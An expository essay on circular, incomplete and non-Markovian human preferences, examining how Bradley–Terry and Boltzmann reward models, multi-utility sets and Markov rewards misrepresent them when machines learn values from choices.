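*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) objects to Tversky's standard with the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the circle appears only when her choices from different days are added together.

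Switching between rankings can explain circular choices only up to a limit. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three links in a circle. So however often a person switches, the rates at which they follow the three links can't add up to more than 2, an average of two-thirds per link. The adviser is exactly at this limit. Someone who follows each link 75% of the time has a total of 2.25, so switching between rankings can't explain their choices.

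For a circle of five gambles the limit is 4. The rates of Tversky's first subject add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits of this kind together and found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight subjects. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limits significantly, which is about as many as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance.

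This makes Tversky's experiment weak evidence for circular preferences, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive. Passing the test only means that changing rankings could have produced the choices. A person with a fixed circular preference would also pass if mistakes led them to follow each preference in the circle only 60% of the time.

Later experiments have found stronger evidence of circular choices. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which some people still broke the limits when their choices were analysed with the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People were transitive much more often when the display helped them take in each option as a whole.

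Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate circular preferences from mistakes. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes on them, so a circle that comes from mistakes should contain some slow choices. They count a preference for x over y as established only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. They applied this test to two existing data sets on gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. When they could establish every preference around a possible circle, the preferences formed a circle 19% of the time in the larger data set and 14% in the smaller.

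Their method depends on the link between the strength of a preference and how fast the person acts on it. If the adviser answered every question equally quickly, the method would classify her preferences as circular. The smaller data set was also already in dispute. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, had criticised how the original researchers identified people with circular preferences.

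The employer's rule may not be the main source of circles, as Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any rule of that type. Another source is a preference for whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Take three lotteries that each pay one of three amounts with equal probability: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, and so does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a circle without making a mistake or overlooking anything. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a circle could be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum has argued that changing rankings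 combined with random errors could also explain their results.

Some people, then, probably have circular preferences among gambles that researchers designed to elicit such preferences. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary choices.

### What a Bradley–Terry model infers

Suppose that someone really does choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. Developers who train reward models on human comparisons most often use the Bradley–Terry model. As Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, explain, it makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two utilities:

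$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(u(x) - u(y))\bigr)}$$

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with $\beta = 1$.

A 75% preference requires a utility gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. To fit this person, A would have to be 1.10 above B, B 1.10 above C, and C 1.10 above A. But the gaps around a circle must add up to 0, and these add up to 3.30, so no utilities fit exactly. If the record has equally many comparisons of each pair, the most likely utilities are those that match each option's overall win rate. Each option wins 75% of the time against one rival and 25% against the other, an average of 50%, so all three get the same utility and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

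The inferred reward describes a person who doesn't care which option they get and chooses at random. Someone who really did toss a coin every time would get the same utilities. The difference between the two people appears only in how well the model fits. Log loss, a standard measure of fit, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Predicting the true rates gives

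$$-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln 0.25 = 0.562.$$

For the coin-tosser, no model can be expected to do better than 0.693. A developer who looks only at the Bradley–Terry fit can't tell whether another model would do better, but a little data is enough to find out. With 20 choices per pair in exactly these proportions, the observed choices are about 2,600 times more likely under the 75% predictions than under the 50% ones.

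The result also depends on how often the person answers each question. If the record has ten times as many comparisons of A with B and of B with C as of C with A, the best fit ranks A above B and B above C. It predicts that the person will choose A over C 83% of the time, but they do so 25% of the time. The person hasn't changed, so the ranking comes entirely from the mix of questions.

### Scoring pairs instead of options

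One repair is to model pairs of options instead of giving each option its own number. A general preference model takes a pair of options and returns the probability that the person prefers the first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the same idea, taken from a 1974 paper by the economist Wayne Shafer. They replace the difference $u(x) - u(y)$ with a function $v(x,y)$ that only has to change sign when $x$ and $y$ are swapped. Setting $v(A,B)$, $v(B,C)$ and $v(C,A)$ all to 1.10 reproduces the person's choices and lowers the loss to 0.562.

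A language model has to compare answers that nobody has compared before, so a table of pairs isn't enough. A general preference model can instead give each answer several numbers and calculate the score for a pair from both sets. Two numbers per option are enough for this circle. They place A, B and C at equal distances around a clock face, and each option beats the next one clockwise.

This flexibility makes the model worse at predicting new comparisons. With tea, coffee and water, two observed pairs were enough to predict the third. If $v$ can be any function that changes sign, then the person's choices between A and B and between B and C don't help us predict the choice between A and C.

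The model also doesn't identify a best option, since every option loses to another. Suppose a machine chooses by knockout contest. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. Tversky pointed out that an employer or college with circular preferences has this problem, because the order of the comparisons decides who gets the job or the place.

Nash learning from human feedback adds a rule for choosing. It treats the choice as a game in which two players each propose an option, possibly at random, and the person's preference decides who wins. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It outputs this policy without assigning scores to the options.

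In the example, the equilibrium is to serve A, B and C with probability one-third each, as in rock-paper-scissors. Always serving A would lose to C 75% of the time, while the random mix wins half the time against anything. Under the three equal Bradley–Terry utilities, the same mix is optimal, but so is serving A every time.

When the circle is lopsided, the two methods disagree outright. Suppose the person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. A has the highest average win rate, 65%, so if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A the highest utility. A machine maximising that utility always serves A. The Nash policy serves C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, because C beats A.

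A person with circular preferences may not want a machine to draw lots. Their choices among A, B and C don't show how they feel about lotteries over the three. Those choices also don't establish that the right policy is the one that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a standard the developer has added.

### Circles made by several people

Drawing lots is easier to defend when the circle comes from disagreement among people. Suppose three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, although nobody's own preferences are circular. The numbers are the same as for the adviser, with people in place of weekdays. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785.

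Developers often pool comparisons from many people to train one reward model, so the pooled record can contain a circle even if no one's values do. Because the two-thirds limit also applies here, people with transitive rankings can't produce a pooled circle in which the majorities average 75%. Below the limit, the record alone is not enough to tell whether any individual's preferences are circular.

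The fix depends on where the circle comes from. If it comes from three people who disagree, a machine can learn a utility function for each of them, and somebody then has to decide how to weigh the three. For the adviser, the machine can add the day of the week to the state, just as adding the morning's drink helped with the drinker who wanted variety. A utility function fails to exist only when one person's preferences are circular at a single moment.

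### The money pump

If circular preferences are mistakes, a machine should perhaps correct them instead of representing them. The usual argument that they are mistakes is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back, so they end up with what they started with but three cents poorer.

A person who knows that these three offers are coming can avoid the trap. Once she holds C, she can see that taking B would lead her to take A next. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between keeping C and paying two more cents to end up with A. She prefers C to A, so she keeps C and has paid only one cent.

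A different series of offers costs her money even though she looks ahead. She holds A, and a trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. The first is to pay a cent and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a cent, and she prefers the latter, so she pays the cent. She could keep A for free by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan, but at the third she would have to act against her preference for C.

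Both money pumps require a trader who knows her preferences and controls what she is offered. Partly for this reason, Tversky doubted that circular choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually gives good results, unless someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiments. Such exploitation is a greater risk if the machine that has learned her preferences also decides which options she sees.

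Another reply is that the circle disappears if we describe the options more finely. Perhaps "C when I could have had A" is a different thing to her from "C when I could have had B", for instance because she would regret one of them more. There are then six options, and her preferences among them contain no circle. But this trick makes any choices at all consistent, so it explains nothing until someone shows that the difference matters to her. (Choices can also change with the rest of the menu, which is a separate difficulty.)

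Even if the money pump shows that she should change one of her preferences, it doesn't show which one. Reversing her preference between C and A gives the ranking ABC, reversing the one between A and B gives BCA, and reversing the one between B and C gives CAB. Each ranking puts a different option first, so a machine that picks one makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

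The machine could ask her instead. Tversky cites evidence that people who see that their choices run in a circle tend to revise them. One of his subjects, shown the record of his choices, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the rule that produces such circles, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky's car buyer example has the same difficulty. The buyer starts with the basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. With every accessory added, the price is $2,593, and he finds he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for the extras. He can break the circle by refusing one of the accessories or by deciding that the full set is worth $504, and the money-pump argument gives no reason to prefer either.

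## A person who cannot rank two options

Circular preferences contain more comparisons than a utility function can satisfy, but preferences can also contain too few to rank every option. Suppose a student has two job offers, one from a law firm and one from an orchestra, and after long thought she doesn't prefer either. The law firm then offers a slightly higher salary and slightly more interesting cases. She prefers the improved law job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra job.

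If law and music had been equally good for her, anything better than law would also have been better than music. The improved law job is better than the original one but not better than music, so the two careers were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. By contrast, a shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup takes whichever is a penny cheaper.

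No utility function fits her preferences, because a utility function could represent her inability to rank the two options only as a tie. Her preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of completeness, although they contain no cycle.

### Four explanations of her hesitation

One step in the argument is that if she doesn't prefer the improved law job to music, it isn't better for her. People who explain her hesitation differently disagree about whether this follows.

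She may have a utility function that makes one career better for her, but not yet know which one. Her ignorance would produce this pattern only if she also lacked definite probabilities for how each career would turn out, or couldn't calculate the expected utilities. Otherwise, she could compare the expected utilities, and a small improvement to either career would break a tie.

"A better career" may instead be vague, as "tall" is. Some ways of making the phrase precise rank law higher and others rank music higher, and no hidden fact settles which is right. Or the careers may be incomparable, so that no comparison between them holds.

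The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects all three explanations. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she gives the example of two desserts that differ in quality without either being better. They aren't equal, and she thinks tossing a coin would be the wrong response. She calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Options on a par can still be compared. One argument for this compares a career in music with a law job so bad that music is clearly better, then improves the law job in small steps. It would be odd if one small step made two comparable careers incomparable, so law and music must still be comparable after the improvements. However, the same form of argument would prove that adding millimetres never makes a short person tall, so someone who favours the vagueness explanation can easily reply.

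All four explanations predict the same hesitation, but the best way to help her depends on which one is true. A month's trial in each job might reveal her ranking if she has one but doesn't know it, whereas there is no ranking to discover if the careers are incomparable or on a par.

### A set of utility functions

Suppose that she cares about security and creative fulfilment, and scores the jobs as follows.

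| Job | Security | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 3 |
| Improved law | 3.1 | 1.1 |

She prefers one job to another only if it scores higher on both counts. She therefore prefers the improved law job to the original one, but she can't rank either against music.

The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for such people. He found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes him. One way to drop completeness is to keep a single utility function but require only that a preferred option have a higher expected utility. A higher expected utility then doesn't imply a preference. Economists call such a function an Aumann utility. The average of her two scores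 is an Aumann utility, giving law 2, music 2 and improved law 2.1. So is a mixture with 20% of the weight on security, which gives 1.4, 2.6 and 1.5. Both functions rank improved law above law, which is her only preference, but the first ranks improved law above music and the second ranks it below. Someone who knew only one of these functions couldn't tell which of its rankings were her preferences.

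(Aumann had to correct part of the theory. In Aumann (1964), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, he reported that one theorem was false as stated, though it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the two scores do here.)

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ instead. For any two gambles $p$ and $q$,

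$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The person has a preference between two options if every function in the set ranks them the same way, and otherwise has none. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists if the person's preferences satisfy all the standard axioms except completeness, and if the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. Leonetti (2025) answered a question they had left open by showing that a similar characterisation fails for some uncountable sets of outcomes. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) connected the two approaches by proving that every function in the set can be an Aumann utility.

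The set records all of the student's preferences, including the pairs of options she can't rank. It also applies to gambles. Suppose the orchestra needs a lawyer, and the student scores that job 1.9 on both counts. She can't rank it against law or music. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected score of 2 on both counts, so she prefers the coin toss to the orchestra's legal job.

The zero point and unit of each score are arbitrary, as they are for a single utility function. Adding every weighted average of the two scores to the set also does not change her preferences, because if both scores favour a job, so do all their averages. Her preferences alone do not determine what the scores represent. They might represent different tastes, as in this example, or different beliefs, such as beliefs about her chances of succeeding as a musician.

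### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth reaches the same structure from a different starting point in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his example, a person who has a pepperoni pizza won't swap it for mushroom, and if they had the mushroom pizza, they wouldn't swap it for pepperoni. They would swap either one for a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth models this person as a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap. Each member, or subagent, has an ordinary utility function, so the model represents the person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

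He shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without circles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for both the pizzas and the student's jobs. With finitely many options, this number is finite.

Wentworth also considers a single function that gives the preferred option a higher value whenever the person has a preference, which is the Aumann utility without gambles. He objects that it treats a missing preference as an undiscovered one. On his account, the committee really wants to keep what it has, so the current position matters. Someone who records the student turning down music while she holds the law job will infer a preference for law, but would have inferred a preference for music if she had started in the orchestra.

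Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, and he bets that a full analysis of a brain would find several optimisers negotiating rather than one. The mathematics doesn't support that bet, because a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a brain contains several optimisers, just as a perfect Boltzmann fit was no evidence of a reward function.

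Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument. *Why Subagents?* claimed that incomplete preferences need not leave a person worse off, but his *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that they do. Suppose the student has an equal chance of starting out in law or in music. Someone will then offer her music if she starts in law, or the improved law job if she starts in music. If her two subagents can veto trades, each blocks one of the offers, and she ends up in law or music with equal chances. If they agree in advance to accept both offers, she ends up in music or improved law with equal chances. Her chance of a career in music is the same, and the improved law job replaces the original one, so both subagents gain.

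In general, the subagents may need to randomise how often each gives up its veto, so that the chance of the middle option stays fixed. Wentworth concludes that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them and become a utility maximiser. He presents the argument as an intuitive sketch, and it assumes the subagents expect the same offers.

Even if it succeeds, it doesn't reveal a ranking of law and music. In the agreement above, improved law ranks above music, and music ranks above law. Suppose instead that the orchestra is the employer likely to improve its job. The profitable agreement is then to swap music for law and law for the improved music job, which ranks law above music. Her values are the same in both cases, so the ranking comes from the offers she expects.

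### What a Boltzmann model infers about her

Suppose a researcher makes the student choose between each pair of jobs many times. When neither job is better on both scores, the student tosses a coin. She always chooses the improved law job over the original one, and she chooses music over either law job half the time.

Because she chooses law and music equally often, the Boltzmann model assigns them the same utility. It therefore predicts that she will choose improved law over law as often as she chooses it over music, whatever the utility of improved law. In fact, she chooses it over law 100% of the time and over music 50% of the time.

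The algorithm still returns its best fit. If the record has equally many comparisons of each pair, that fit puts improved law 0.76 above music and music 0.76 above law, with $\beta = 1$. It predicts that she will choose improved law over music 68% of the time, music over law 68%, and improved law over law 82%. A machine relying on these utilities would advise her to turn down the original law job for the orchestra. She has never shown that preference. If the orchestra had improved its offer instead of the law firm, the best fit would have put law above music by the same amount. (The economists Bernheim and Rangel build a partial ranking that leaves such inconsistent pairs unranked.)

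A poor fit suggests that the model is wrong, but not that she lacks a ranking. Suppose another student always has one, but the importance she gives to security changes from one choice to the next. Her utility for a job is

$$u = w \times \text{security} + (1-w) \times \text{fulfilment},$$

with a new weight $w$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. Law scores $1 + 2w$ and music scores $3 - 2w$, so she chooses law whenever $w$ is above 0.5, which is half the time. Improved law scores $1.1 + 2w$. It always beats law, and it beats music whenever $w$ is above 0.475. She therefore chooses improved law over law 100% of the time and over music 52.5% of the time, against 100% and 50% for the undecided student. A researcher would need about 3,100 choices between improved law and music to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level.

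With a larger improvement, we need fewer choices to tell these two students apart. If the law firm raises its scores to 4 and 2, the undecided student still tosses a coin, but the one with changing weights now chooses law 75% of the time, so about 30 choices would usually be enough. However, this only rules out uniformly distributed weights. A student who cares only about security half the time and only about fulfilment the other half would choose exactly as the undecided student does between every pair of jobs.

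Offering more options can help distinguish an undecided person from someone who maximises a weighted average. Suppose a choice between law and music also includes the orchestra's legal job, which scores 1.9 on both measures. Nobody who maximises a weighted average will take it, because at any weight either law or music scores at least 2. An undecided person who picks at random among the jobs that no other job beats on both scores will take it a third of the time. But this test depends on how undecided people pick, which the theory of incomplete preferences does not specify.

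The distinction matters because a machine could get a ranking from the student with changing weights by asking what she wants today, but the undecided student has no ranking to report.

### When the machine mistakes indecision for error

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how forced choices affect a machine meant to help a person. In the game it studies, the machine learns a person's utility from her choices and can then carry out a new proposal itself, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

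If the person always picks what is better for her, the machine can't do worse by letting her decide than by choosing for her. If she sometimes picks wrongly and the machine knows her utility exactly, letting her decide is never the best action, because her mistakes can only make the outcome worse. If the machine is still uncertain about her utility, it may do better by deferring to her, since she knows something it doesn't.

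Benavoli and colleagues then consider a rational person with two utilities who has to choose between options she can't rank. They assume that she averages the utilities with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. They prove that if the weight varies only a little, she looks to the machine like someone with a single utility who makes random errors. For each pair of options, the size of the errors is proportional to how differently the two utilities rate the change from one option to the other.

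Suppose the student's weight averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Moving from law to improved law raises both scores by 0.1, so the scores don't conflict and she makes no apparent errors. Moving from music to improved law raises security by 2.1 and lowers fulfilment by 1.9. Here she picks improved law only about 69% of the time, which makes her look very unreliable. A machine that is certain of her average utility will treat the other 31% of her choices as mistakes and stop letting her decide.

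Benavoli and colleagues infer from this that the usual procedure for aligning language models, which makes people pick one of two answers, is flawed from the start. Their proof supports the narrower claim that forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone, and that this leads to a bad decision when the machine has no uncertainty about her utility. It doesn't show how much of the inconsistency in real preference data comes from indecision and how much from carelessness.

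Benavoli and colleagues let the person say that two options are incomparable, and they give the machine a utility for each of her competing aims. They prove that if she is rational, letting her decide is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by their standard for comparing results with several utilities. This guarantee is limited, because if the machine proposes music to a student who holds the law job, imposing music isn't dominated either. The student keeps her job in the model because they add a rule that nothing changes when neither option is better.

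### Letting people decline to choose

A machine can learn two utilities if people can keep more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person who was shown small sets of options and could keep every option she had not ruled out. From 100 such answers, their method recovered the shape of both hidden utilities, but not their scales. They had set the number of utilities to two in advance, and the simulated person followed the rule that the method assumed.

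Drago and colleagues let people label two courses of behaviour as incomparable, then infer a reward with several dimensions. They found that with several objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility differences. Training can therefore settle in a false minimum, at a reward that isn't the best fit. Their bound on the resulting error contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero.

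People might also press a "no preference" button because two options are equally good, not because they can't rank them. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how to use choices to distinguish indifference from indecision. If a person is indifferent between two options, replacing one with the other on any menu won't change which of the remaining options she would choose. If she is undecided, some third option will reveal a difference between the two. The student, for example, would choose the improved law job over the original one but would still be undecided between the improved job and music. A machine can therefore test for indecision by improving one option slightly and asking again.

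One improvement isn't enough to rule out a single utility function, because she might have one and overlook small differences. Suppose she notices only gaps larger than 0.1, and her utilities are 0 for law, 0.06 for music and 0.12 for improved law. She will prefer improved law to law and report no preference between music and either of them, as in the small-improvement argument.

A second improvement to the law job can rule this out. Suppose she notices when the firm improves its offer again, but still can't choose between music and either the original or the twice-improved job. Because she notices each improvement, the two together must be worth more than twice her threshold. But music is within one threshold of both the original and the twice-improved job, so those two jobs can be at most two thresholds apart. No single utility function with a fixed threshold fits these answers. The same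 arithmetic rules out a fixed cost of changing jobs as the reason she keeps whichever one she has, although a higher cost for changing profession than for changing law jobs could still explain it.

### Acting on a set of utilities

An assistant that has both of the student's scores for each job can rule out any job that scores lower on both than another available job. If all three offers are open, it can drop the original law job and leave her with the improved law job and the music job.

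This becomes less useful as the number of utilities grows. Suppose options' scores on these utilities are independent of each other. With two utilities, one option in a randomly chosen pair scores higher on both half the time. With five, one option scores higher on all of them in about 6% of pairs, and with ten, in about one pair in 500. An assistant that must represent many of a person's aims separately can therefore discard almost no options.

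Adding up the scores would always produce an answer, but the answer would depend on arbitrary units. Multiplying every fulfilment score by 10 doesn't alter the student's preferences, yet it raises music's total to 31 and law's to 13. Multiplying the security scores instead reverses the result. Choosing the job whose lowest score is highest also depends on the units, and other rules for combining objectives need weights or priorities that her preferences don't determine.

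The assistant could toss a coin, which Chang's account rejects, or leave her in whatever job she already has, which gives great importance to where she happened to start. Letting her decide makes sense under all four explanations of her hesitation. But it takes her time, so it suits a choice of career better than the hundreds of small choices that people would want an assistant to make for them. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to help people choose careers and decide whether to marry, and she welcomes the help. She leads a project on how machines should handle hard choices, supported by a British government research grant, which the Oxford Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model*.

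If the assistant does choose for her, it must also keep track of what she has given up. Suppose it swaps her improved law job for music, and a year later swaps music for the original law job. She couldn't rank the two jobs in either swap, but she ends up with a job that is worse on both counts than the one she started with. The assistant can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already passed up. Under this rule, it should turn down the original law job if she once gave up the improved one, but may accept it if she has only ever been a musician. So its description of her situation has to include her past offers, just as the drinker's had to include the morning's drink.

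## A person with priorities, limits and aversion to risk

The student could not compare some of the jobs. Some people can say which of any two plans they prefer, and their preferences never form a cycle, but still no scalar Markovian reward ranks the plans as they do.

Suppose that a woman will spend each of the next two days either at work (W) or with her family (F), and wants some of each. She likes WF and FW equally and prefers both to WW and FF. A reward that depends only on the day and the act consists of four numbers, $r_1(W)$, $r_1(F)$, $r_2(W)$ and $r_2(F)$. Whatever they are,

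$$G(WF) + G(FW) = r_1(W)+r_2(F)+r_1(F)+r_2(W) = G(WW)+G(FF).$$

If both mixed plans had higher returns than both unmixed ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the second day's numbers. She has the same problem as the drinker who wanted variety. Several less obvious rankings fail because of the same equation.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a goal as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of courses of events. They prove that under each definition, no Markovian reward can express some goals. For example, a designer might want a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. Any reward that makes all four one-way policies optimal also makes it optimal to change direction.

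To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. Human goals aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this how many of them lack a reward function.

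Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It looks for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and gives a lower return to every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies, which a designer may have but an observer trying to infer someone's values does not.

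### Combining two aims

We could instead describe the woman with two rewards, one that counts her working days and one that counts her family days, and a rule for combining them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule is a weighted sum.

The proof relies on how expected returns are calculated. We multiply the reward for each action in each state by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, then add up the results. Every expected return is therefore a linear function of the same expected counts. If the single reward's return depends only on the returns of the two original rewards, it must be a weighted sum of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups in 1955, with people's utilities in place of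 the rewards.

A weighted sum of the two scores doesn't describe the woman. If work has the larger weight, WW is best, and if family does, FF is best. With equal weights, all four plans tie. One rule that does describe her ranks plans by the lower of their two scores. WF and FW score 1 for both work and family, so their lower score is 1, while the lower score for WW and FF is 0.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to this worst-case rule and three others. Under a lexicographic rule, the second aim matters only when policies tie on the first. A threshold rule counts how many scores reach a set level. A constraint rule first brings one score up to a set level and then maximises the other. No single reward reproduces any of these four rules, except in degenerate cases. The worst-case rule is degenerate if the same score is always the lower one, and the constraint rule is degenerate if every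 policy reaches the set level or none exceeds it.

### A limit on work

Suppose a mother wants at least two days a week with her family and, once she has those, as many working days as possible. She works five days a week and takes off whichever two suit her. An observer who treats every day as the same state sees her work on five days out of seven. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the reward for work is higher than the reward for family by $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92.

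A machine that maximises this reward will make her work all seven days, because the model treats her family days as mistakes. A machine that instead matches how often she works, by choosing work with probability 5/7 each day, will give her fewer than two family days in 36% of weeks.

The observer could record the day of the week. If she always takes Saturday and Sunday off, a reward that favours work from Monday to Friday and family at the weekend makes her usual week optimal. Such a reward exists for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's construction showed.

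Matching only the best policies is therefore a much weaker requirement than matching the whole ranking, though some goals fail it too. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones if and only if the set contains every policy that uses only the allowed actions in each state, for some list of allowed actions. For example, a reward can make WF the only optimal plan, but it can't make WF and FW optimal without also making WW and FF optimal. It also can't make tossing a coin the only optimal policy.

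Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because a learning machine rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. When the aim is to learn someone's values, the whole ranking also matters because circumstances change. Suppose a business trip takes up the mother's weekend. She would take two weekdays off to make up for it, but the inferred reward still favours work on every weekday, so a machine that relies on it will have her work seven days in a row.

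### Aversion to risk

Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually describe this preference with a concave function $f$ of the total reward, which rises more slowly as the total grows. With $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

We might hope to find a new reward whose return is always $f$ of the old return. The two-day equation shows why this fails. Suppose each day brings a reward of 0 or 1, without discounting. The new returns would have to satisfy

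$$f(1) + f(1) = f(2) + f(0),$$

but for the square root, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.41. Any strictly concave function fails in the same way, because the second unit always adds less than the first.

Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result. If two rewards rank all infinite courses of events in the same way, and the discount rate is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The discount condition ensures that streams of just two rewards can reach every total between the lowest and the highest, much as binary digits can represent every number between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs this condition, but it does need some lower limit on the discount rate. With a rate of 0.1, the first step on which two streams differ can outweigh everything after it. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then rank all streams exactly as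 0, 0.6 and 1 do, although neither return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Researchers usually set the rate to 0.9 or higher.

This bears on a dispute about whether reward maximisation could account for all of intelligence. The computer scientist David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that it could, and wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote this passage and argue against it in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that Silver and colleagues were right about weighted combinations. Their claim about risk aversion is true only if the state keeps track of the reward received so far.

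### Being able to go back

Some people value having an option even if they never use it. Suppose a scientist accepts a post abroad because her university will hold her old job for her, and then stays abroad permanently. An observer who records only where she works will infer that she likes working abroad. If she is then offered another foreign post with no right to return, a machine relying on this inference will accept it for her.

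Skalse and Abate call a goal modal if it concerns what is possible and not only what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". They represent it with a reward that depends on the environment's transition function as well as on the state and the action. In any one environment, the transition function is fixed, so we can work out this reward's values in advance and use an ordinary reward that ranks the policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function doesn't affect the ranking. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with some ordinary goals, which have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

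Recording the scientist's whole past doesn't help, because her past doesn't include the return journey she could have made. The observer could add "can return" to the description of each state, but somebody would have to realise that returning matters to her and then work out which states she can return from. Skalse and Abate sketch a learner that would work out the latter itself. While learning its main task, it would learn how well it could carry out a side task, such as getting back to the start, and its reward would depend on that estimate. They haven't built it, and a designer would still have to choose the side task.

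### Which failures a larger state repairs

As with the drinker, adding the first choice to the state solves the problem with the two-day plan. Bowling and colleagues showed that this approach works for anyone with a utility function over histories, provided the state records enough of the past.

A risk-averse person who maximizes the average of a concave function of her total return has such a utility function, though her state needs to include the return so far. Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the past.

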